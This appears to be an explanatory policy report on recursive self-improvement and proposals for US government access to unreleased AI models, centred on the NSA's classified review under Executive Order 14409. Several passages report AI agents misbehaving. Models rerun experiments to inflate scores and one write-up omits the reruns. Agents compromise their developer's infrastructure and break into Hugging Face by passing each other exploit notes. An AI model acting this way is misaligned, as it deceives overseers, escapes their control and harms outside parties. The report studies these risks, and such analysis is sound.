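# Recursive self-improvement as a national security question: proposals for government access to unreleased AI models

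## What recursive self-improvement and internal models are, and why governments see a security question

Recursive self-improvement happens when an AI system helps make a more capable AI system, which then does the same, so that gains compound. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". For decades it remained speculation about the far future. In 2026 US officials and legislators began to treat it as a national security issue. By then the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, were using their newest models to help build the next ones.

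Much of that work happens before anyone outside the company has seen the model. An internal model is one that a company has built but not released; some proposals call it an undisclosed model. Internal deployment is the company's own use of such a model, including to develop further models. During internal deployment, a government may know no more about the model than the public does. Officials, companies and policy groups have proposed ways to give governments more information, but they disagree about which agency should examine the models, how early, and with what powers.

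### Where automation ends and recursion begins

AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces new AI. It is a broader category than recursive self-improvement, and it ranges from a model finishing a programmer's line of code to a model taking on a week of a team's experiments. Neither has to be recursive self-improvement.

The *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit that works on emerging security problems, defines recursive self-improvement in two steps: an AI system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The second step distinguishes recursion from automation. It is hard to observe because the institute expects gains to build up across models,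 tools and the software that connects groups of AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps), rather than come from a single breakthrough. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written by Krystal Jackson for the institute, addresses how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The same model can be a coding assistant in one team and part of a self-improving loop in another, depending on its tools, permissions and computing budget, so testing the model alone cannot establish whether a company is engaged in recursive self-improvement. The institute also acknowledges that there is no agreement on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

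In mid-2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely worded instruction. This was a high degree of automation, but it was not compounding improvement, because Luna is less capable than Sol. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the launch, OpenAI placed the whole GPT-5.6 family below its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

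Companies define "full" recursion more strictly than the institute does. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and write that "we are not there yet". Under the institute's definition, recursive self-improvement is already "emerging in tangible ways". A legal duty triggered by recursive self-improvement would therefore start at quite different times depending on which definition the drafters used.

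Suppose that people working alone need twelve months to produce each new generation of models. If AI doubles their pace once, every later generation takes six months. If each generation doubles the pace again, the intervals run 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and in theory any number of generations would fit into two years. In practice, some parts of research speed up less than others. Favaro and Clark point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With 80% of the work going ten times faster, research as a whole goes about 3.6 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its engineers produce so much code that human review has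 become a bottleneck. Whether recursive self-improvement could keep accelerating depends largely on how fast the share of work done by humans shrinks and on how much computing power the experiments need.

### From the end of training to public release

Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and staff can try these before the final version exists. Once a version is good enough, researchers use it for their own work while colleagues test it for dangerous abilities. Anthropic lists "Claude Mythos Preview (internal access)" separately from Claude Mythos Preview in its charts, and in March 2026 the company was already polling its research staff about how much the model raised their output.

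Outside testers may come next. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint, a version it called "railfree", and the model's raw written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. Trusted partners follow. These are organisations that get a powerful model before the public does, usually to strengthen cyber defences. According to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, OpenAI opened the model to its trusted partners on 26 June 2026. It published the system card for the wider launch thirteen days later, on 9 July. Outsiders cannot date the stage before the partners had access, when only OpenAI had the model.

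Companies have several reasons to hold a model back. Safety testing takes time, and so does building filters that block dangerous requests. A model that finds software flaws can do more good if defenders have it before attackers do. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic programme that gives defenders early access, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and patching them became the hard part. Serving millions of customers also takes chips that researchers want. Holding a model back can also protect a competitive advantage, because a model that speeds up research is valuable to its owner even without paying customers, and rivals can train their own models on a released model's outputs.

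Sometimes a company restricts even its own staff's access to an internal model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that a model it called Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety policy, and moved all work on the model into more secure research environments. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on how AI was changing its research, described the episode a month later.

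### How much AI speeds up AI research

Output is the easiest thing to count. Anthropic reported that Claude, its family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark call that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, since it measures quantity rather than quality. In the March poll of 130 research employees, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic itself expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Such polls deserve little weight. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.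 It also noted that, in its own research, people rarely gave calibrated estimates of their own productivity.

OpenAI reported a similar trend. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had done less total work than humans. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, even in August. OpenAI warned that such numbers are easy to gather but hard to interpret, and that its supply of computing power had also grown.

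A more relevant measure is how often AI agents complete the research tasks they are assigned. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finished real research tasks without human help, and groups the tasks by how long a person would need. The agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success depended more on the kind of work than on its length. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's comment that "humans are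 still central to AI development".

This method has two limitations. OpenAI explained in its September report that an AI classifier judged the outcomes and that sessions with uncertain outcomes were left out. The researchers also choose what to delegate, so the sample shifts as they learn what agents are good at. A rising rate could partly reflect researchers choosing more suitable tasks. The rate could equally understate progress if people give better agents harder work.

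The gains are much larger when someone else has set the goal and the scoring method. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. As Anthropic notes, the 52-fold figure depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the figure itself. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a team of agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the performance achieved by training on correct answers. Two human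 researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, posed a harder version of the same question. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique slowed training, and correcting for that reduced the figure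 to 15%. Claude Fable 5 produced no useful improvement. Newer models that had probably memorised the paper did better but still did not match its method. Owen and Bye infer that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as having one.

How the models reported their work matters nearly as much. Both repeated near-identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and the transcripts show they had recognized this would inflate the result. One write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and the other left them out. A person would have had to check everything, which would have used up much of the time saved.

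The Anthropic and Epoch AI results are compatible. Epoch AI started from a strong baseline and compared the agents with a discovery good enough to publish, while Anthropic's agents worked on a problem on which two people had made only modest progress in a week. Together, the results suggest that current models are very good at searching a space that someone has defined and much less reliable at finding a new one. A smaller Anthropic study of research judgement is consistent with this. Its staff picked 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models for the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

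None of these measures gives the overall pace of progress. METR tried to estimate it for one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to its records on training, computing power and the scores of internal models, and let it interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI, and converts this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Lifland and colleagues now forecast that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. OpenAI's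 own target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

The doubling is the strongest evidence that AI R&D automation is already changing the pace of the field, and also the hardest to check. Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that much of the hidden material could be read in more than one way. According to Mowshowitz, the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 once recent internal models were included, so anyone who could see only released models would have underestimated it.

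### What a two-month lead amounts to

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

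That rate allows a rough estimate of what a government misses if it sees a model only on release. If a company's internal model is two months ahead of its public one, the lead is 2/3.6, or 0.56, of a doubling, and the internal model's horizon would be about 1.5 times as long (2^0.56). With a public model at 27 hours, the internal one would be at about 40 hours. With a six-month lead, the internal model's horizon would be about 3.2 times as long.

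The two months are an assumption, since companies do not routinely publish how far ahead their internal models are. The estimate also depends on internal models following the same trend as public ones. A horizon 1.5 times as long does not make a model 1.5 times as capable or as dangerous. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the number measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the problem, as a freelance contractor would be. Most real work is messier. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of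 the evaluations useful.

A smooth average doesn't show when a model crosses a capability threshold, and for security this is its most serious omission. A model slightly better than its predecessor may be the first that can break into a certain class of system, and then a lead of even a few weeks matters. The calculation also leaves out that a company can run thousands of copies of its internal model at once, with far more computing power than any customer would buy.

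### Theft by a foreign state

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights of an internal model would gain the lead it gave its owner, perhaps without the owner noticing. AI R&D automation makes such a theft more serious, because the thief could use a model that speeds up AI research to develop a successor. How much the thief gained would depend on chips, since agents and their experiments use a great deal of computing power. A state short of chips would gain less from the same weights.

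On this argument, the government mainly needs to see the company's defences: where the weights are, who can reach them, how the company vets its staff, and what intrusions it has noticed. It needs to know roughly how capable the model is to judge how strong those defences should be, but it does not need to run the model. Intelligence agencies that know who is trying to break in can also share useful information with the company. The main objection is that access carries its own risk, because each additional office that holds the weights, or detailed notes on how a company trained them, is another target. Testing a model on the company's own servers, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, avoids copying the weights, but it means relying on the company to provide the version it says it provides.

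### Capabilities the government does not know of

An internal model may have capabilities that matter for national security before any official knows the model exists. Cyber attack is the usual example because the evidence for it is strongest. Mythos Preview found ten thousand vulnerabilities in systems that the US government also depends on. Later in 2026, unreleased models uncovered weaknesses in encryption, which states use to keep secrets. OpenAI found its first signs of critical cyber capability in Astra while the model was still in training.

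Here the government needs early access to the model itself with its safeguards off, because tests of a protected version mostly measure the safeguards. The testers also need security clearances, since only someone who knows the state's secret tools and weak points can tell whether a model has found something new. Company test results could replace some of this testing, and companies know best how to get the most out of their own models, but they cannot check what a model finds against state secrets they do not have.

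Officials who learn of a powerful capability may also want to use it. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank, noted reports in June 2026 that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. An agency that both attacks and defends has to decide whether to have each software flaw repaired or keep it for use in attacks. Sceptics of early access see this as a reason to have civilians examine the models as well.

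### Loss of human control

The third worry is that people could lose control of AI even without a foreign enemy. If models do most of the work of building their successors, people may lose the ability to check, correct or stop those successors. Favaro and Clark describe one possible future, of which they say they are very unsure, in which the rare cases where today's models act against their developers' intentions compound from one generation to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood", until nobody is in control. OpenAI has written that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. In September 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

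On 20 July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The incident is alarming even if the agents were not hostile. The agents that padded their scores in Epoch AI's test are a less dramatic example of the same problem. A company that relied on similarly inflated reports about safety research would believe that it had solved problems that it had not.

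A single test before release would not show the government much of this, because the danger lies in how the company uses the model. Officials would need ongoing access to records of what internal agents did, any incidents, how much of the agents' activity is monitored, and which decisions people still make. They would also need to track how the company uses its computing power. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its use of processors for that class of model fell by a further 59% within a week, but researchers made up about 85% of the drop by running other experiments on the freed machines. An agency that tracked only the restricted model would have mistaken this shift for a sharp slowdown.

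Many people who accept the other two arguments doubt this one. They can point to the 15% in Epoch AI's test, and to the fact that people still set the direction at both companies. Others accept the danger but doubt that it is a matter for security agencies, which specialize in foreign threats and secrecy. Doubts about timing have weakened since METR's assessment of Anthropic, but doubts about who should do the monitoring have not.

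### The agencies, and the rules before 2026

Five US government bodies recur in the proposals. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects signals intelligence, breaks codes and protects classified systems. It also runs the classified review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the civilian AI testing unit in the Department of Commerce. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure defend theirs. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, decides which sensitive technologies may go to foreign countries and foreign nationals. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies and coordinates what they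 collect and whom they warn.

The US government has required companies to report on unreleased models once before. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to report training that was under way or planned, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Because the requirement applied to training, it covered models that a company had not released and might never release. Officials received only information and had no right to run a model or power to stop one. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but never completed it. President Trump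 revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

Internal deployment became a policy subject of its own in April 2025, when Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They observed that safety rules and company policies mostly took effect at release, and warned of two risks. A company could lose control of models that were automating its research, or it could gain so much from them, unseen, that it escaped democratic checks. They proposed that companies extend their safety policies to internal use and share information about it with governments. In August 2025 Oscar Delaney and Ashwin Acharya of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, made a shorter case in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. They described unreleased models as a great American advantage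 and, for the same reason, an overlooked weakness, open to theft from outside and misbehaviour within. Both papers were suggestions from outside groups and relied largely on forecasts, since no company had yet published detailed figures on how much its models were speeding up its own research.

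## The NSA's classified review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, sixteen months after he revoked Biden's reporting requirement. The order, which is in force, gives the government a new, voluntary route to unreleased models. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose hacking abilities pass a classified threshold, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. A developer may then let officials examine such a model for up to 30 days before outside partners get it.

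Trump issued the order in response to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them. In its summary of the order, the House Republican Policy Committee describes the danger in general terms, as models that can find unknown vulnerabilities, write the code to exploit them and run complex cyber operations with little human help. The order does not mention recursive self-improvement or AI R&D automation, but it bears on both because it gives federal officials a way to see a powerful model while the developer is still working on it.

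### Ninety days, then thirty

In the spring of 2026, officials disagreed about who should test frontier models and whether testing should be voluntary. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department both wanted to do the testing, and the administration seemed to prefer the spy agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026). An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with each model, but Trump dropped it in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony. He told reporters that the US was leading China and that he did not want to do "anything that's gonna get in the way of that lead", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

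David Sacks, who had left his post as White House AI czar but still advised the president, strongly influenced the final version. Some of those involved wanted a mandatory scheme, but Sacks secured a voluntary one with a 30-day window, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). He and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for a clause against mandatory licensing. Sacks argued that 30 days would let companies take part "without delaying new model releases".

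His argument has some force because the field moves so fast. In November, METR found that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizons of the best models grow about 1.2-fold in 30 days and 1.8-fold in 90. A company that held back a finished model for 90 days could face much stronger competition on release. Developers already spend weeks testing a model themselves, so a 30-day review can run alongside that work.

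### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three cabinet members 60 days, until 1 August, to produce a classified benchmarking process and a threshold above which a model counts as covered. The process is a set of secret tests of how well a model can hack. The three are the Treasury secretary; the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary), acting through the NSA director; and the homeland security secretary, acting through the director of CISA. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House; the president's science adviser; and the Commerce Department, through NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI.

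The NSA director then makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. None of them can veto it. The Commerce Department helps to design the tests but is not listed among those consulted on the determination. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) drew attention to the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

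The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. The sentence granting this power follows one about the threshold, so on a strict reading the director sets the threshold and the test scores determine which models meet it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) interprets the power as deciding which systems meet the threshold, which would leave room for judgement about individual models. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how its model scored.

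Christopher Koopman heads the Abundance Institute, a US group that favours light regulation of new technology. He objected that companies can decline the programme but "can't decline the label", because they can neither see nor contest the benchmark. He is right about released models, which the NSA can test as any customer could. But the NSA can label an internal model only if the company comes forward, since the order gives the agency no power to demand the model or ask whether one exists.

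Once a model has the label, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". That release can come before the public one, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Under the order's timetable, the government could have had GPT-5.6 Sol from 27 May, 30 days before OpenAI opened it to partners and 43 days before the public launch.

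The order also sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a company could comply by letting officials use a model for one afternoon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis for members of Congress, raises the possibility that reviewers will not have enough time to identify the risks.

The government and the developer jointly choose the trusted partners, aiming to protect critical infrastructure. In the order, Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cyber tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Early access is therefore partly a way to get the models to defenders, and officials learn from the testing which models are worth providing.

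Companies that take part have to trust the government with valuable secrets. Access is subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, but the order does not specify what those conditions are. A company also could not enforce them through the order, because section 5 says the order creates no legal rights against the government. If an official leaked a training method, the company would need a contract or some other law to sue under. The Congressional Research Service also sees a risk that attackers will target the government's files on these models, and notes that participants may face probing questions about a model's architecture and training data.

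Section 3 ends with the clause that Sacks and Baasch wanted, which bars anyone from reading the section as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. The clause stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority but leaves their other legal powers unchanged, so it is narrower than the explicit prohibition on licensing that Defense One describes. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models off the market, which the clause did not prevent.

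### Models "under development"

The review could include internal models, because developers may ask the government to determine "whether model(s) under development" count as covered frontier models. The order sets no limit on how early a company can ask. A company could submit a checkpoint from the middle of training, and officials would then know about the model months before the public did.

The access provision is narrower. Its 30-day window is counted back from a planned release to partners, so it never opens for a model that a company intends to keep for its own researchers. Such a model could receive the label without officials ever getting the access that is supposed to follow. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, has proposed extending the order to cover this case.

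Officials can hardly tell whether an unfinished model passes a secret test without running it, so the determination requires some access. The order sets no time limit for that stage, and its protections for company secrets appear only in the later provision on 30-day access. The order also leaves unclear whether further training requires a new determination, although a model that narrowly fails the test may pass it easily two months later. It does not address whether the company can keep using the model to build a successor while officials decide.

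In August the administration chose a narrow approach. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, reports that officials at a White House meeting encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes technical sense because an early checkpoint can differ a lot from the finished model, so a test of it may soon be out of date. But it means that the government could review a model after most of its internal deployment has taken place. Anthropic's researchers, for example, were already using Mythos Preview in March, before the company announced it in April.

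One leaked detail may point in the other direction. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reads "employees" as the company's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment directly, and a company would lose the use of its best research tool for up to a month. The word could equally refer to government employees, which would fit the order's conditions on insider risk and the storage rules Axios also describes. The second reading seems more likely to me, but the published reports do not settle the question.

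The months before release can also be dangerous. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nolan recounts that OpenAI researchers later traced the behaviour to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. Over time, the agents used these notes to share partial exploits and divide up work. A review of a nearly finished model would come too late to catch such conduct, even if the model were covered.

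### A threshold for hacking

The benchmarks measure only "advanced cyber capabilities." Suppose a company trains a model on its own research code and experiment records. The model becomes excellent at proposing training methods and running experiments, but is mediocre at breaking into computers. It would not be a covered frontier model under the order, however much it sped up the company's work. If the company then used it to build a successor that was very good at hacking, the NSA would have grounds to label only the successor.

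How likely this is depends on how closely a model's hacking ability tracks its ability to do AI research. Today the two overlap heavily, because both require a model to understand and write complicated software. Breaking Defense reports that Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking tool and discovered Mythos's hacking ability afterwards. A cyber threshold would therefore probably catch most of the strongest general-purpose models, but it is a poor guide to how much a model contributes to AI research. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 below its own "High" level for self-improvement, and the White House still asked for a limited release on security grounds. A developer could also deliberately reduce a model's hacking ability while keeping its research ability.

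The framework that officials wrote over the summer may be broader. According to Axios' sources, it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Officials could apply that definition to a model that automates AI research if they considered such automation a national security risk. But the framework doesn't define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks, and the NSA director's determination is still based on cyber tests.

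### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework by the deadline. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through the document with a larger group of companies. Officials did not let them scan or photograph it, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reported that companies were essentially working from memory.

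Leaks have revealed only part of how the review works. Various administration officials review the models, with no single office in charge. The models stay in high-security environments, and detailed logs record who uses them. By September the companies still had basic questions about how to approach the government and who would see their models. One source told Axios that officials had in effect defined a frontier model by telling companies they would know when they were making a new one. The framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, a gap that the Hugging Face breach had made obvious.

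The framework does not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The NSA can download those models and test them without asking anyone. The exclusion is harder to justify for American open-weight models. A company cannot recall weights once it has published them, so a check before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one.

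The White House does not plan to publish the framework, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* first reported. Trump's order makes the benchmarking secret, and the case for that is fairly strong, because published tests would let developers train for them and show foreign states which attacks the NSA takes most seriously. But the order does not classify the framework, which mostly concerns procedure. An official told Axios only that the administration would not "broadcast" everything that was unclassified. The White House did not reply when Semafor asked for its reasons. Yet officials had told companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

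Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology with rules that are both secret and voluntary (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public cannot work if only technology companies know its contents. Lori Trahan, a Democratic House member and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the job publicly. That argument usually leads to a larger role for CAISI.

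Smaller developers have a more practical complaint. Industry figures told Semafor that developers not invited to the briefing may stay out of the programme because they know too little about it. Companies that publish their weights do not know whether they could submit a model. According to Nolan, they also worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from left and right wants the document published. Companies trying to catch up do benefit from exclusion because they face one less hurdle before release, but they cannot weigh that benefit against the drawbacks without reading the rules.

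### "All the models"

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Bethesda, Maryland, "We want access to all the models". He added that many conversations with frontier model companies were under way, but did not name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model.

Kosiba's wish has no legal force and, taken literally, goes well beyond the order, which offers the NSA only models that are above the cyber threshold and that developers volunteer. It is also unclear what he meant by access. Defense One lists three possibilities: using a model through a company's own service, running a copy inside a government environment, and getting access to test the security of classified networks. None of these has to involve the review under Executive Order 14409, which tests how well the model itself can hack.

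Kosiba may have been thinking at least as much about using the models. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay and to avoid depending on one supplier. The NSA was already trying out Anthropic's Mythos, even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk. Officials told The New York Times that the agency was using the model to test the defences of US military networks, and was also testing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

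The agency that labels models is therefore also an eager customer for them. This helps with testing, because people who use such tools every day are good judges of what is new. It also gives the NSA a reason unrelated to public safety to want early access. Kosiba promised that people would "double-, triple-check" that the agency's use of AI complied with the law. This addresses worries about surveillance, but not the question of what the NSA would do with a capability it found in a company's unreleased model.

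### Who takes part, and how freely

The evidence is clearest for OpenAI. On 2 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the administration's voluntary review of the forthcoming Astra model a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Google gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, while officials were still writing the framework. Anthropic says it is strengthening its work with the government on pre-release testing. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements that gave NIST access to major new models before and after release.

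The evidence is weaker for Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. All three attended the August briefing, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, lists all six as participants. Neither identifies a model that any of the three has submitted. Forlini adds that some smaller companies attended but does not name them.

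At the end of September, a slightly different group of companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a separate White House agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. The agreement comes closer than the order to addressing internal deployment, because the companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement, and each company's progress reports go to a committee of its own board.

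Whether participation in the NSA's review is truly voluntary is disputed. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners with government approval. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI presented its cooperation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). In a statement quoted by The National (2026), the company called the limited release a "short-term step" while it helped the administration develop the framework. But Tom's Hardware reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval.

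Critics with different politics have concluded that this amounts to licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the same charge and warns that a president could secretly favour one company's model over a rival's, or give political allies early access as "trusted partners".

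The GPT-5.6 episode is imperfect evidence for this charge because it predated the framework and the request came from the White House, not the NSA. Nothing in the order penalises a company that declines a review. But a source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and reports late in 2026 that the NSA had slowed unreleased models made it harder to tell whether it was giving advice or permission. The Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic less than two weeks before the White House made its request to OpenAI, so any company deciding whether to refuse had to consider that the government might do the same to it.

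## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a government licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement was in force for 18 days. It did not depend on Anthropic's consent, unlike the NSA review of unreleased models that Trump had created by order ten days earlier, which is voluntary for developers. Anthropic had already released both models, but the requirement also covered the company's own foreign employees, which makes it the nearest precedent for a government deciding who may work with a model inside an AI company.

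### Eighteen days

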